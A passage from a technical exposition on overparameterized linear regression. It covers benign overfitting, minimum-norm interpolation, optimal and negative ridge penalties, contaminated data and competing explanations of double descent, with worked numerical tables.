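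The formula for general Σ, in which the retained fractions λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) add up to n, gives the same expression for the noise. If k eigenvalues are much larger than κ and the rest are much smaller, the fractions are about 1 for the first group and λᵢ/κ for the second. If k is also small compared with n, κ is close to the tail's total variance divided by n. The sum of the squared fractions, divided by n, is then about k/n + n/R_k. When this is small, the absorbed noise is about σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

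### Five large directions and 10,000 small ones

With 100 observations, five eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, r₀ is only 15, but r₅ and R₅ are both 10,000, so k* = 5 for any C up to 100. The expression equals 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06, and the absorbed noise is 0.053σ² by the large-size formula. Holzmüller's lower bound is 0.01σ², so most of the noise error comes from the five directions with eigenvalue 1.

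The matrix XXᵀ is the sum of a part from the five large directions and a part from the small ones. For Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalues of the second part all lie between about 8 and 12, so it is nearly 10 times the identity. The fit therefore behaves like ridge regression on the large directions with a penalty of 10. Estimating their five coefficients from 100 observations adds about 5σ²/100 to the prediction error.

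The 10,000 small directions fit whatever the large ones leave over, which is mostly noise. The squares of their coefficients sum to about 100σ²/10 = 10σ². At each training input, their contributions add up to exactly this remainder, because the coefficients were fitted to it. At a new input, the signs of the contributions are unrelated, so they mostly cancel. The variance of their sum is 0.001 × 10σ², or 0.01σ².

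Fitting the noise does little harm only if the small directions have enough variance to absorb it, but not so much that they fit the signal in place of the large directions. In the next table, the small eigenvalues vary and the signal, of variance 1, lies in the five large directions. The values come from the large-size formula.

| Each small eigenvalue | Total variance of small directions | Missed signal | Absorbed noise, divided by σ² |
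|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.062 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.010 |
| 1 (isotropic) | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

With σ² = 0.04, the fit in the second row has a risk of 0.051, not far above the minimum of 0.04, although it passes through every noisy response. The isotropic fit absorbs the least noise, but its predictions are useless.

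The error also depends on where the signal lies, as in the earlier two-level example. In the second row, a signal in the small directions would give a missed-signal term of 1.03. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derive an exact error for models with a few large eigenvalues. Overfitting in these models is benign, tempered (the excess risk settles at a positive constant) or catastrophic, depending on the size of those eigenvalues and the alignment of their eigenvectors with the signal.

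### Spectra that decay too fast or too slowly

Benign overfitting is rare if Σ stays fixed while n grows. Bartlett and colleagues consider a Σ with infinitely many eigenvalues, the jth proportional to j^(−α) ln^(−β)(j + 1), where β is an exponent and not the coefficient vector. Such a spectrum is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1.

When α is above 1, the eigenvalues decay too fast. The rank r_k grows only in proportion to k, so k* is a fixed fraction of n and the noise's contribution to the error does not vanish as n grows, in agreement with the formula for general Σ. When α is below 1, or when α = 1 and β is at most 1, the eigenvalues decay so slowly that the total variance of the inputs is infinite.

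Even the benign case is of little practical use. For α = 1 and β = 2, both k*/n and n/R_k* shrink like 1/ln n, so increasing n from 100 to 10,000 only halves them.

The range of benign eigenvalue sequences is much wider when p is finite and grows with n. Eigenvalues of j^(−1/2) up to j = p are benign if p grows faster than n but more slowly than n². Exponentially decaying eigenvalues fall far too fast to be benign on their own, but they become benign if each of the p directions also has a small extra variance ε, provided that p is much larger than n and the total extra variance εp is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The lower limit on εp keeps k* small compared with n, because k* is roughly the number of directions with eigenvalues above εp/n, which grows like ln(n/(εp)).

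Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting typically occurs in spaces of very high but finite dimension with constant or slowly decaying eigenvalues. They wanted to explain why neural networks can fit noisy labels and still predict well. Very wide networks are approximately linear in their parameters, but the inputs of that linear model don't have the independent components that the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to these networks.

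### Noise absorbed against signal lost

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, ask how well an interpolating solution can predict if it need not be the shortest. They define the ideal interpolator as the coefficient vector with the lowest error at new inputs among all those that fit the training data exactly. Finding it requires knowing β, so it can serve only as a benchmark.

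For Gaussian inputs, the smallest excess risk among vectors that fit the data exactly has a simple formula. Let d be the difference between a candidate vector and β. The candidate fits the data exactly when Xd = ε, and its excess risk is dᵀΣd. Minimising this risk is equivalent to the minimum-norm problem with isotropic inputs and pure noise as the response, so the minimum is σ²n/(p − n − 1) for every Σ. With 100 observations and 10,000 variables, it is about 0.01σ². Fitting the noise exactly therefore need not add much error when there are many more variables than observations. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the added error tends to zero as p grows, under mild conditions on the variables.

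A method must also find the signal, and minimum-norm least squares can lose it by spreading it over other variables, which they call "bleeding". In their Fourier interpretation, suppose the data are at 100 equally spaced points on a circle and the variables are 10,000 complex exponentials of different frequencies. Frequencies that differ by a multiple of 100 have identical values at all 100 points, so each frequency has 99 aliases. If the true function is a single frequency with coefficient 1, the minimum-norm solution gives it and each alias a coefficient of 0.01. The squared error is 0.99² + 99 × 0.01² = 0.99. The same division makes the noise harmless, because spreading each component of the noise over 100 frequencies reduces its squared length to a hundredth.

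Unequal variances change how the shortest solution divides the weight. If the true frequency has variance 1 and each alias has variance 0.001, the true one receives 1/1.099, or 91%, of the coefficient. The solution also retains 83% of the noise variance at that frequency. Favouring a direction preserves its signal but adds nearly σ²/n in noise, and summing this noise over k* favoured directions gives the term k*/n.

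Solutions that use few variables have the opposite problem. The interpolating solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients can pick out a sparse signal, but it also concentrates the noise on a few variables, where the noise adds more to the prediction error. Muthukumar and colleagues combine the two approaches by first recovering the signal with a sparse method and then interpolating what is left with a minimum-norm fit. For sparse signals, the resulting error is of the best order any interpolating solution can reach.

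*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other measures of the coefficient vector's length and to non-Gaussian inputs. For Euclidean length it recovers the criteria of Bartlett and colleagues. For the sum of absolute coefficients, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

### A sharper bound on the missed signal, and ridge

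The 2019 bound on the missed signal is loose. For the second row of the table, it is a constant times √(15/100) ≈ 0.39, while the actual value is 0.009. The bound depends on β only through its length, so it doesn't account for the signal lying in the large directions.

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, split the signal at k. They include a ridge penalty λ, which may be zero. Let T be the total variance of the tail and βᵢ the component of β along the i-th eigenvector. Up to constants, their bounds are

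- missed signal: Σ_{i>k} λᵢβᵢ² + ((λ + T)/n)² Σ_{i≤k} βᵢ²/λᵢ
- absorbed noise: σ² ( k/n + n Σ_{i>k} λᵢ² / (λ + T)² ).

The fit recovers none of the signal in the tail, so all of that signal's variance counts as error. Signal in the large directions adds error only through shrinkage, which grows with λ + T. In the second row of the table, the first bound is (10/100)² = 0.01, which is almost exactly right.

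These bounds no longer require independent components. The rows of X must be sub-Gaussian, and the matrix formed by adding λ times the identity to the tail's part of XXᵀ must have eigenvalues within a constant factor of one another. For λ = 0, it is enough that the tail has a large effective rank and that its part of each input is rarely much shorter than usual. Tsigler and Bartlett also prove lower bounds of the same order, but for these they assume independent components and average the missed signal over random signs of the coefficients.

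The penalty and the tail variance T enter only through their sum. When the eigenvalues decay fast, T is too small and an explicit penalty has to make up the difference. For eigenvalues of 1/j² and 40 observations, noise adds 0.98σ² to the prediction error of minimum-norm least squares. Tsigler and Bartlett suggest a penalty of nλₖ₊₁ in this regime. With k = 5 the penalty is 1.1, and the large-size formula then gives a noise contribution of 0.10σ². When T is already large, a small positive penalty makes little difference.

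If T is too large, a negative penalty can cancel part of it. In the third row of the table, where T is 100, a penalty of −50 lowers the missed signal from 0.26 to 0.12 and raises the absorbed noise from 0.022σ² to 0.065σ². With σ² = 0.04, this cuts the excess risk from 0.26 to 0.12. A negative penalty helps only if the signal is strong relative to the noise, and its magnitude must be smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

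### Correlated errors and shifted responses

So far the errors have been independent of each other. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, allow correlated errors, as in time series or grouped data. They show that the absorbed noise depends on the errors' covariance matrix only through its trace, the sum of the error variances. For independent Gaussian inputs this follows from symmetry, because rotating the n observations among themselves leaves the distribution of X unchanged. The average absorbed noise therefore depends only on the error vector's expected squared length, not on its direction.

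The same argument covers outliers added to the responses without regard to the inputs. Werner (2026) simulated this case in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*. The basic design had 50 training observations, 20 relevant variables, between 5 and 5,000 fitted variables, and signal-to-noise ratios from 0.1 to 5. Werner added 100 to a tenth, a quarter or half of the training responses, kept the test data clean, and averaged over 500 repetitions.

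With clean data and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 or 5, the test error was lowest at p = 20, peaked at p = 50, then fell and levelled off above its earlier minimum. With contaminated responses, the error rose until the peak and then fell all the way to p = 5,000, where it was comparable to the error with clean training data. Werner calls this robustness surprising and reports that the minimum-norm fit outperformed methods designed to resist outliers.

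The exact Gaussian formulas give numerical values for these curves. In this example, the inputs are isotropic and the coefficients are standard normal. The signal variance averages 20 and the noise variance is 4, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.

| Training responses raised by 100 | Risk at p = 20 | Risk at p = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 23.8 |
| 5 of 50 | 696 | 33.9 |
| 25 of 50 | 3,455 | 74.4 |

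Always predicting zero has a risk of 24. With 5,000 isotropic variables, the fit misses 99% of the signal and its predictions are close to zero, which is also why outliers hardly affect it. This weak robustness has limits. In one of Werner's larger simulations, with 200 observations and a tenth of the responses shifted by 10,000, the formula gives an added error of about 526,000 at p = 4,000.

Large eigenvalues increase the effect of contamination, as the term k*/n predicts. Werner also used correlated inputs with covariance I + 0.25·11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. At p = 5,000 this matrix has one eigenvalue of 1,251, and the rest are 1. Under the large-size formula, the share of absorbed noise rises from 0.010 to 0.027, so shifting five responses adds about 27 to the risk instead of 10. Contamination also raised the error considerably in the simulations with these inputs at p = 5,000.

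When every input had mean 5 instead of 0, the error with contaminated responses still fell after the peak, but only to about its level at small p. This is probably because the common mean works as an intercept. If a tenth of the responses are 100 too high, the average response is 10 too high, and so is every new prediction. This adds about 10² = 100 to the risk, however many variables there are.

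The comparison with robust methods also needs care. One of them, sparse least trimmed squares, fits the half of the observations that agree best with each other. When half the responses were shifted, its error was around 5,000 at every p. Such data give no way to identify the clean half, and choosing the shifted half in 50% of runs would produce an average error of that size.

### Contaminated and missing inputs

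Werner also contaminated the inputs, adding 100 to a tenth of the cells in the selected rows. The error curves for minimum-norm least squares barely changed. Above the threshold, this is partly because a contaminated row is about 30 times as long as a clean one, so a much shorter coefficient vector can fit its response and the row has little influence on the minimum-norm solution. At p = 5 the rule contaminates no cells, because a tenth of 5 rounds down to zero.

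Missing entries do milder damage. Suppose the inputs are isotropic, a tenth of the training entries are missing at random, and the analyst replaces them with zeros. The missing entries' contribution to the response is uncorrelated with the remaining inputs, so it acts like extra noise of variance 0.1‖β‖². If the inputs are correlated, replacing missing entries with zeros also distorts the covariances between variables, which changes the coefficients being estimated.

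Park and Lee (2025), in *Overparametrized linear regression with noisy and missing data*, propose a minimum-norm estimator that corrects for measurement error and missing entries, and another that is robust to outlying responses. They prove risk bounds that extend those of Bartlett and colleagues to such data, and in their simulations both estimators predicted better than conventional ones. Werner's simulations, by contrast, show how the uncorrected fit behaves.

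### Absorbed noise as information

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) uses information theory to describe the same noise term. It distinguishes the information a fitted model stores about the training labels from expressed information, which is the information about the training sample that reaches the model's predictions at new inputs. When labels take finitely many values, every interpolating model stores the same amount of label noise, because one can read every label back from the model. Stored information therefore cannot distinguish good interpolating fits from bad ones.

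For minimum-norm least squares with Gaussian noise and a fixed X, the prediction at a new input is Gaussian, with some variance v due to the training noise. An exact real number can carry infinite information, so Nikolaou adds independent Gaussian noise of variance s² to the prediction. The noisy prediction then carries ½ ln(1 + v/s²) nats of information about the training noise. As s² grows, 2s² times this quantity tends to v. The average of v over new inputs is the absorbed noise that Bartlett and colleagues bound.

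The identity is correct, but it restates the variance and adds no new condition on Σ. Nikolaou also writes that minimum-norm interpolation is benign precisely when expressed information from the label noise vanishes, but that condition omits the missed signal. In the table of small eigenvalues, the absorbed noise falls from 0.062σ² to 0.010σ² while the missed signal grows from almost nothing to 0.99. An analyst who chose the fit with the least expressed information would therefore choose the worst predictor whenever σ² is below about 19. Nikolaou acknowledges this problem for model selection in regression, where choosing the smallest variance works well only among candidates with similar bias.

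## More observations, ridge penalties and what the peak means

The risk formula of Belkin and colleagues also applies when p is fixed and n grows. More data can then make the predictions worse, as the physicists' learning curves had shown. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) is mainly about this problem and works out the effect of a single extra observation.

The table uses p = D = 100 isotropic Gaussian variables, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Its last column is for the ridge penalty discussed below and comes from the large-size formula.

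| n | Missed signal | Absorbed noise | Risk, no penalty | Risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 3.92 | 3.98 | 0.23 |
| 102 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.04 | 0.21 |
| 120 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Up to n = 100, each observation adds one direction to the row space and lowers the missed signal by 0.01 on average. The absorbed noise is the term that grows. For given inputs it is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, and Nakkiran shows that a new input x raises this trace by

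(1 + ‖(Xᵀ)⁺x‖²) / ‖x_⊥‖²,

where x_⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to all the earlier inputs. The increase is positive whatever the inputs are. It is large when x_⊥ is short, as it often is near the threshold. For Gaussian inputs the increase averages (p − 1)/((p − n − 1)(p − n − 2)). The 41st observation therefore adds 0.001 to the risk through noise, the 80th adds 0.0104, slightly more than the 0.01 it saves, and the 98th adds 1.98.

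Below the threshold, the risk is lowest at n = 79, and it does not return to that level until n = 112. An analyst with 98 observations would predict better after discarding 19 of them. The extra observations carry information about β, but the minimum-norm fit uses it badly.

The harm occurs in typical samples, not just a few unlucky ones. With 95 observations the mean error is 1.04 and the median is about 0.8, and even that median is twice the mean error with 80 observations. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives central limit theorems for the risk and confirms the effect, under certain assumptions, by comparing confidence intervals at different sample sizes.

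Nakkiran averages over the training inputs before computing the bias, so at n = 80 the missed signal of 0.20 splits into a bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16.

### A ridge penalty that removes the peak

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that with the best ridge penalty λ, an extra observation never raises the expected risk. The theorem assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs, Gaussian noise and no omitted variables. It holds for every β, every noise level and every finite n and p. The best penalty is

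λ* = pσ²/‖β‖²,

which is 4 in the example and agrees with the best weight decay in Krogh and Hertz's 1992 calculation. It does not depend on n.

The excess risk splits by direction, as in Krogh and Hertz's calculation. In terms of the singular values sₖ of X, with sₖ = 0 for k above min(n, p), it is the expected sum, over all p directions, of

(λ²‖β‖²/p + σ²sₖ²)/(sₖ² + λ)².

The same λ* again minimises every term, and each term then equals σ²/(sₖ² + λ*). By the interlacing theorem, adding a row to X never lowers any singular value, so no term can grow.

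This also explains why, without a penalty, a new observation can increase the prediction error. A direction with sₖ = 0 adds ‖β‖²/p, or 0.01, to the error because the fit misses the signal in that direction. Once a new observation makes sₖ positive, the direction instead adds σ²/sₖ² from noise, which is more than 0.01 whenever sₖ² is below 4. With the best penalty, a direction with a small singular value adds slightly less than 0.01.

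Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the risk also falls steadily with n for any fixed λ above λ*, so the penalty does not have to be exactly right. A fixed λ of at least λ*/2 is enough, because the terms in the sum then decrease with sₖ². In the example, any fixed penalty of 2 or more gives a curve without a peak.

A second theorem shows that the risk never rises with the number of variables p when the ridge penalty is the best one for each p. In this setting, the analyst projects D isotropic inputs onto a random p-dimensional subspace and fits a ridge regression there. The same calculation applies to random subsets of variables. Let σₚ² be the average residual variance. The best penalty is Dσₚ²/‖β‖² (the printed lemma has an extra factor of D/p, which does not affect the theorem). One more variable removes ‖β‖²/D of omitted signal and adds one term, at most ‖β‖²/D, to the sum in the risk.

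With 40 observations, D = 100 and σ² = 0.04, minimum-norm least squares on 42 random variables has a risk of 25.4. The best ridge penalty lowers this to about 0.91. When the penalty is tuned, the risk falls from 1.04 with no variables to 0.98 with 20, 0.85 with 60 and 0.66 with 100.

This second result depends on the random choice. In the example with squared coefficients proportional to 1/j² and variables entered in order of size, an unpenalized fit on 14 variables has a risk of 0.12, while the best isotropic ridge fit on all 100 has a risk of 0.66. A well-tuned penalty removes the peak at p = n, but useless variables can still increase the risk.

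### What carries over to other inputs

The theorem can fail when the noise variance depends on the input. In a counterexample by Nakkiran and colleagues, the input is (1, 0) with probability 0.98, and the response is then 1. Otherwise the input is (0, 1) and the response is 20 or −20 at random. The tuned risk is below 8.157 with one observation and above 8.179 with two. The same λ applies to both coordinates, although the noisy one needs a heavy penalty and the clean one needs hardly any.

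For correlated Gaussian inputs, penalising bᵀΣb instead of ‖b‖² keeps the guarantee, because it turns the problem back into the isotropic one. (Nakkiran and colleagues write this penalty with a subscript Σ⁻¹, but the change of variables gives Σ.) An analyst who does not know Σ could estimate it from inputs without responses. However, the modified penalty can lead to a higher excess risk. In the earlier two-level example with all the signal in the 20 large-variance directions, minimum-norm least squares had an excess risk of 0.11. The best excess risk with the modified penalty is 0.62, because it discards the advantage of that alignment.

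Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the ordinary penalty works for every Σ when the inputs and noise are Gaussian. They derived a sufficient condition and checked it numerically in many cases. They also simulated 30 variables, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1, and a signal almost entirely in the low-variance half. Without a penalty, the error peaked twice, near n = 15 and n = 30. With the best penalty, which now varied with n, the error kept falling as n grew. They saw much the same in experiments the theory doesn't cover, with random nonlinear features of clothing images and with convolutional networks, although the networks' tuned error was only "largely monotonic".

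In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) credit Patil and Du (2023) with proving that, in the large-size limit, the tuned risk rises steadily with p/n for inputs with general covariance Σ and a fixed β. The 2024 paper extends this result to new data from a different population and to negative penalties.

Patil and colleagues also collect the known results on the size and sign of the best penalty. Hastie and colleagues showed that for isotropic inputs the best penalty is positive at every ratio p/n and for every β, so minimum-norm least squares is never the best choice for such inputs when the responses are noisy. Dobriban and Wager showed in 2018 that pσ²/‖β‖² is still the best penalty for any Σ if β is random with no preferred direction.

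In practice the analyst knows neither β nor σ². The usual solution is to try several penalties on held-out data. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, compute a penalty more directly, by iterating

λ = σ² · Σ sₖ⁴/(sₖ² + λ)³ / Σ sₖ⁴(vₖ·β)²/(sₖ² + λ)³

with estimates of σ² and β from preliminary ridge fits. If all the (vₖ·β)² equal ‖β‖²/p, this again gives pσ²/‖β‖². In their simulations the method came close to the best error at new inputs, but the equation minimises the error at the old ones. Its right-hand side is positive for any λ ≥ 0, so the iteration never settles on a negative penalty.

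### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez reported in 2020 that the best ridge penalty was negative on some real data sets. According to *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025), they also proved that the best penalty is not positive in a model with a few large eigenvalues, when n and p grow in proportion.

The explanation is that the minimum-norm fit has an implicit ridge penalty. When pure-noise variables supply this penalty, *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that the best explicit penalty is the value given by Nakkiran and colleagues minus the amount the noise variables supply. With 20 real variables, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the best total penalty is 0.8, so if the noise variables supply 1.0, the best explicit penalty is −0.2.

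Wu and Xu (2020) worked out the theory for general Σ in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*. According to the summary of their findings in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, the optimal ridge penalty is negative only if p > n and the signal is strong and well aligned with Σ.

The large-size formula shows where these conditions come from. With a penalty λ, the number κ solves

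a₁ + … + a_p + λ/κ = n, where aᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

and λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of Σ. The risk is

n(σ² + Σ Sᵢ(1 − aᵢ)²)/(n − d₂),

where Sᵢ is again the signal variance along the i-th eigenvector and d₂ the sum of the aᵢ². Now start at λ = 0 with p > n, write wᵢ for aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), and differentiate with respect to κ. A slightly negative penalty lowers the risk when

κ Σ βᵢ²wᵢaᵢ / (σ² + κ Σ βᵢ²wᵢ) > Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

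The right side is a weighted average of the retained fractions aᵢ. Without noise, the left side is the same average with each direction also weighted by βᵢ², so it is larger exactly when the big coefficients tend to lie along the high-variance directions. Noise lowers the left side. If all the βᵢ² are equal, any noise makes the inequality fail, which agrees with Dobriban and Wager.

Below the threshold, κ is zero without a penalty. A small positive penalty reduces the absorbed noise in proportion to κ and adds bias only in proportion to κ², so some positive penalty always lowers the prediction error.

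In the two-level example with the signal in the large directions and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the best penalty is about −1.1, which lowers the excess risk from 0.084 to 0.076. This gain is small, and the estimator becomes unstable if λ is much lower.

Patil and colleagues show that when the new data come from a different population than the training data, the best ridge penalty can be negative even with isotropic training inputs, or with fewer variables than observations.

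### One curve or two procedures

Luan and colleagues respond to the peak differently, by questioning the horizontal axis. They argue that the analyst uses two procedures, one on each side of the threshold. Below it, the analyst fits ordinary least squares, and each larger model contains the smaller ones. Above it, the analyst chooses the shortest of infinitely many solutions, which restricts the models so that they are no longer nested.

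Their remedy is to replace p with a measure of complexity suited to new inputs. The classical degrees of freedom measure how far the training error understates the error at the old inputs. For least squares the gap is 2σ²/n times min(n, p), so all interpolating fits have n degrees of freedom and look equally complex. Luan and colleagues define predictive degrees of freedom in the same way from the error at new inputs, leaving out the part of the gap due to bias. If V is the absorbed noise divided by σ², the result for least squares is

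(min(n, p) + nV)/2.

For Gaussian inputs, its mean is (p/2)(1 + n/(n − p − 1)) below the threshold. Above the threshold, if the inputs are also isotropic, its mean is n(p − 1)/(2(p − n − 1)). Substituting the first mean into their estimate of the risk gives S_p.

They prove that this measure rises with p up to the threshold and, for isotropic inputs, falls with p afterwards. With correlated inputs the fall is not guaranteed. In a simulation with 20 observations, up to 100 variables and 10,000 random correlation matrices, the measure fell or stayed level in 98.4% of steps beyond p = n.

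In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar reach a similar view by another route. They prove that for p > n, the minimum-norm fit makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on the n principal components of the inputs, which are the inputs' coordinates along the right singular vectors of X. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n beyond the threshold, and the p − n excess variables only improve the components. As p increases, the number of components grows until it reaches n, and then the number of excess variables grows.

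They tested this on the handwritten digits that Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal had used. When they fixed the number of excess variables and increased the number of components, the error followed a U-shaped curve. When they fixed the number of components and added excess variables, the error only fell. By switching from one kind of growth to the other before p = n, they could move or remove the peak, and by switching repeatedly they could produce several peaks. They make the same argument for decision trees, where the original experiment first enlarged a single tree and then averaged many.

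Their measure of complexity is the effective number of parameters at new inputs. Every least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training responses, and the measure is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. For least squares this equals nV, so the measure of Luan and colleagues is the average of the classical count and this one. The next table gives both for 40 observations and isotropic Gaussian inputs, with the risk from the example in which variables enter in order of size.

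| p | Classical count | Predictive degrees of freedom | Effective parameters at new inputs | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 20 | 31.1 | 42.1 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 30 | 81.7 | 133 | 0.23 |
| 38 | 38 | 779 | 1,520 | 1.94 |
| 42 | 40 | 820 | 1,600 | 2.03 |
| 60 | 40 | 62.1 | 84.2 | 0.47 |
| 80 | 40 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 40 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 0.67 |

The curve folds back on itself when plotted against either measure. On the branch below the threshold, the risk falls to 0.12 at 14 variables (18 predictive degrees of freedom) and then rises. On the other branch, as p decreases from 100 towards 40, the risk falls to 0.44 at p = 53 (87 degrees of freedom) and then rises. These are the two ordinary U-shapes that Luan and colleagues describe.

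The redrawn curve is correct, but it explains less than it seems to. Both measures contain V, the absorbed noise, which is the part of the risk that produces the peak. Plotting the risk against one of its own components is bound to straighten the peak.

Neither measure determines the risk. The effective number of parameters is almost the same with 20 variables (about 42) as with 80 (about 41), but the risk is 0.13 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. The U-shapes also depend on the order in which the variables enter. If the order is random, the risk on each branch only rises with complexity.

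### Christensen: underfitting

Christensen (2024), in *Double Descent*, keeps the plain parameter count but disputes the cause of double descent, arguing that it is "really about under fitting, rather than over fitting". In this account, models with p < n are too limited to represent the true function, and the second descent comes from models rich enough to approximate it.

The illustration uses 50 correlated input variables, each uniform between −2 and 2. The true function is the sum of z⁴ − 2z² over the 50 variables. Christensen fitted polynomials of increasing degree, without interactions, by minimum-norm least squares. The table gives the mean squared distance between the prediction and the true function.

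| Degree | Coefficients | Error, n = 151 | Error, n = 301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,906 | 4,255 |
| 1 | 51 | 4,801 | 5,384 |
| 2 | 101 | 364 | 260 |
| 3 | 151 | 82,361 | 484 |
| 4 | 201 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 251 | 59.8 | 6.6 |

With 151 observations, the correct fourth-degree model has more coefficients than observations and still predicts far better than any smaller model. Christensen's explanation of the second descent is right for this data set. The prediction error drops from the quadratic model's 364 to 12.3 because the fourth powers enter the fit.

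The cubic model's error peaks because the fit divides the omitted part of the response by small singular values. Underfitting alone does not explain the peak, since the model omits the same fourth powers in both columns but its error is 170 times as large when n equals the number of coefficients. Christensen attributes 80,055 of the total error of 82,361 to bias, because the simulation holds the inputs fixed and the omitted fourth powers are then fixed too. In the Gaussian analysis, the same contribution counts as absorbed noise.

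The second descent can also occur without underfitting. In an earlier example, 42 variables carried all the signal, and adding nine useless ones lowered the risk from 1.69 to 0.42. When p is fixed at 100 and n varies, the model is correct throughout, and the risk still peaks at n = p.

### The peak that remains

The two-procedures argument explains why the curve turns at p = n, where the rank of X stops growing and the effect of an extra variable on the fit changes. It does not explain why the risk is so high there, because the risk rises within a single procedure. In the ordered example, the risk climbs from 0.12 at p = 14 to 1.94 at p = 38, and every fit along the way is ordinary least squares. With 100 variables and a growing sample, it climbs from 0.41 to 3.98 entirely among minimum-norm fits. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar's account can accommodate this second case, since each new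 observation adds a component and leaves one fewer excess variable.

A small fixed ridge penalty removes the change of procedure at the threshold, because for any λ > 0 the ridge solution is unique at every p and the same formula gives it on both sides. With λ = 0.04 in the ordered example, the large-size risk is 0.12 at p = 14, 0.82 at p = 40 and 0.43 at p = 53. The peak remains, but it is lower and finite. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a larger penalty would flatten it.

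Limiting the number of components moves the peak in a similar way. Keeping 20 of 40 components discards the directions with the smallest singular values, which is a form of regularization. So not every linear method has its peak at p = n. For plain minimum-norm least squares with noisy responses, however, Holzmüller's and Mourtada's lower bounds imply that, under their conditions on the inputs, the absorbed noise at p = n is still at least nσ², whatever the axis of the plot.

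A user who has 40 observations and keeps adding variables to a least-squares routine will meet the peak. The user can anticipate it with the two proposed measures. Both depend only on the inputs, so the user can estimate them from the design matrix and a set of new inputs before looking at any response. With 40 observations and p = 38, the average effective number of parameters is 1,520.
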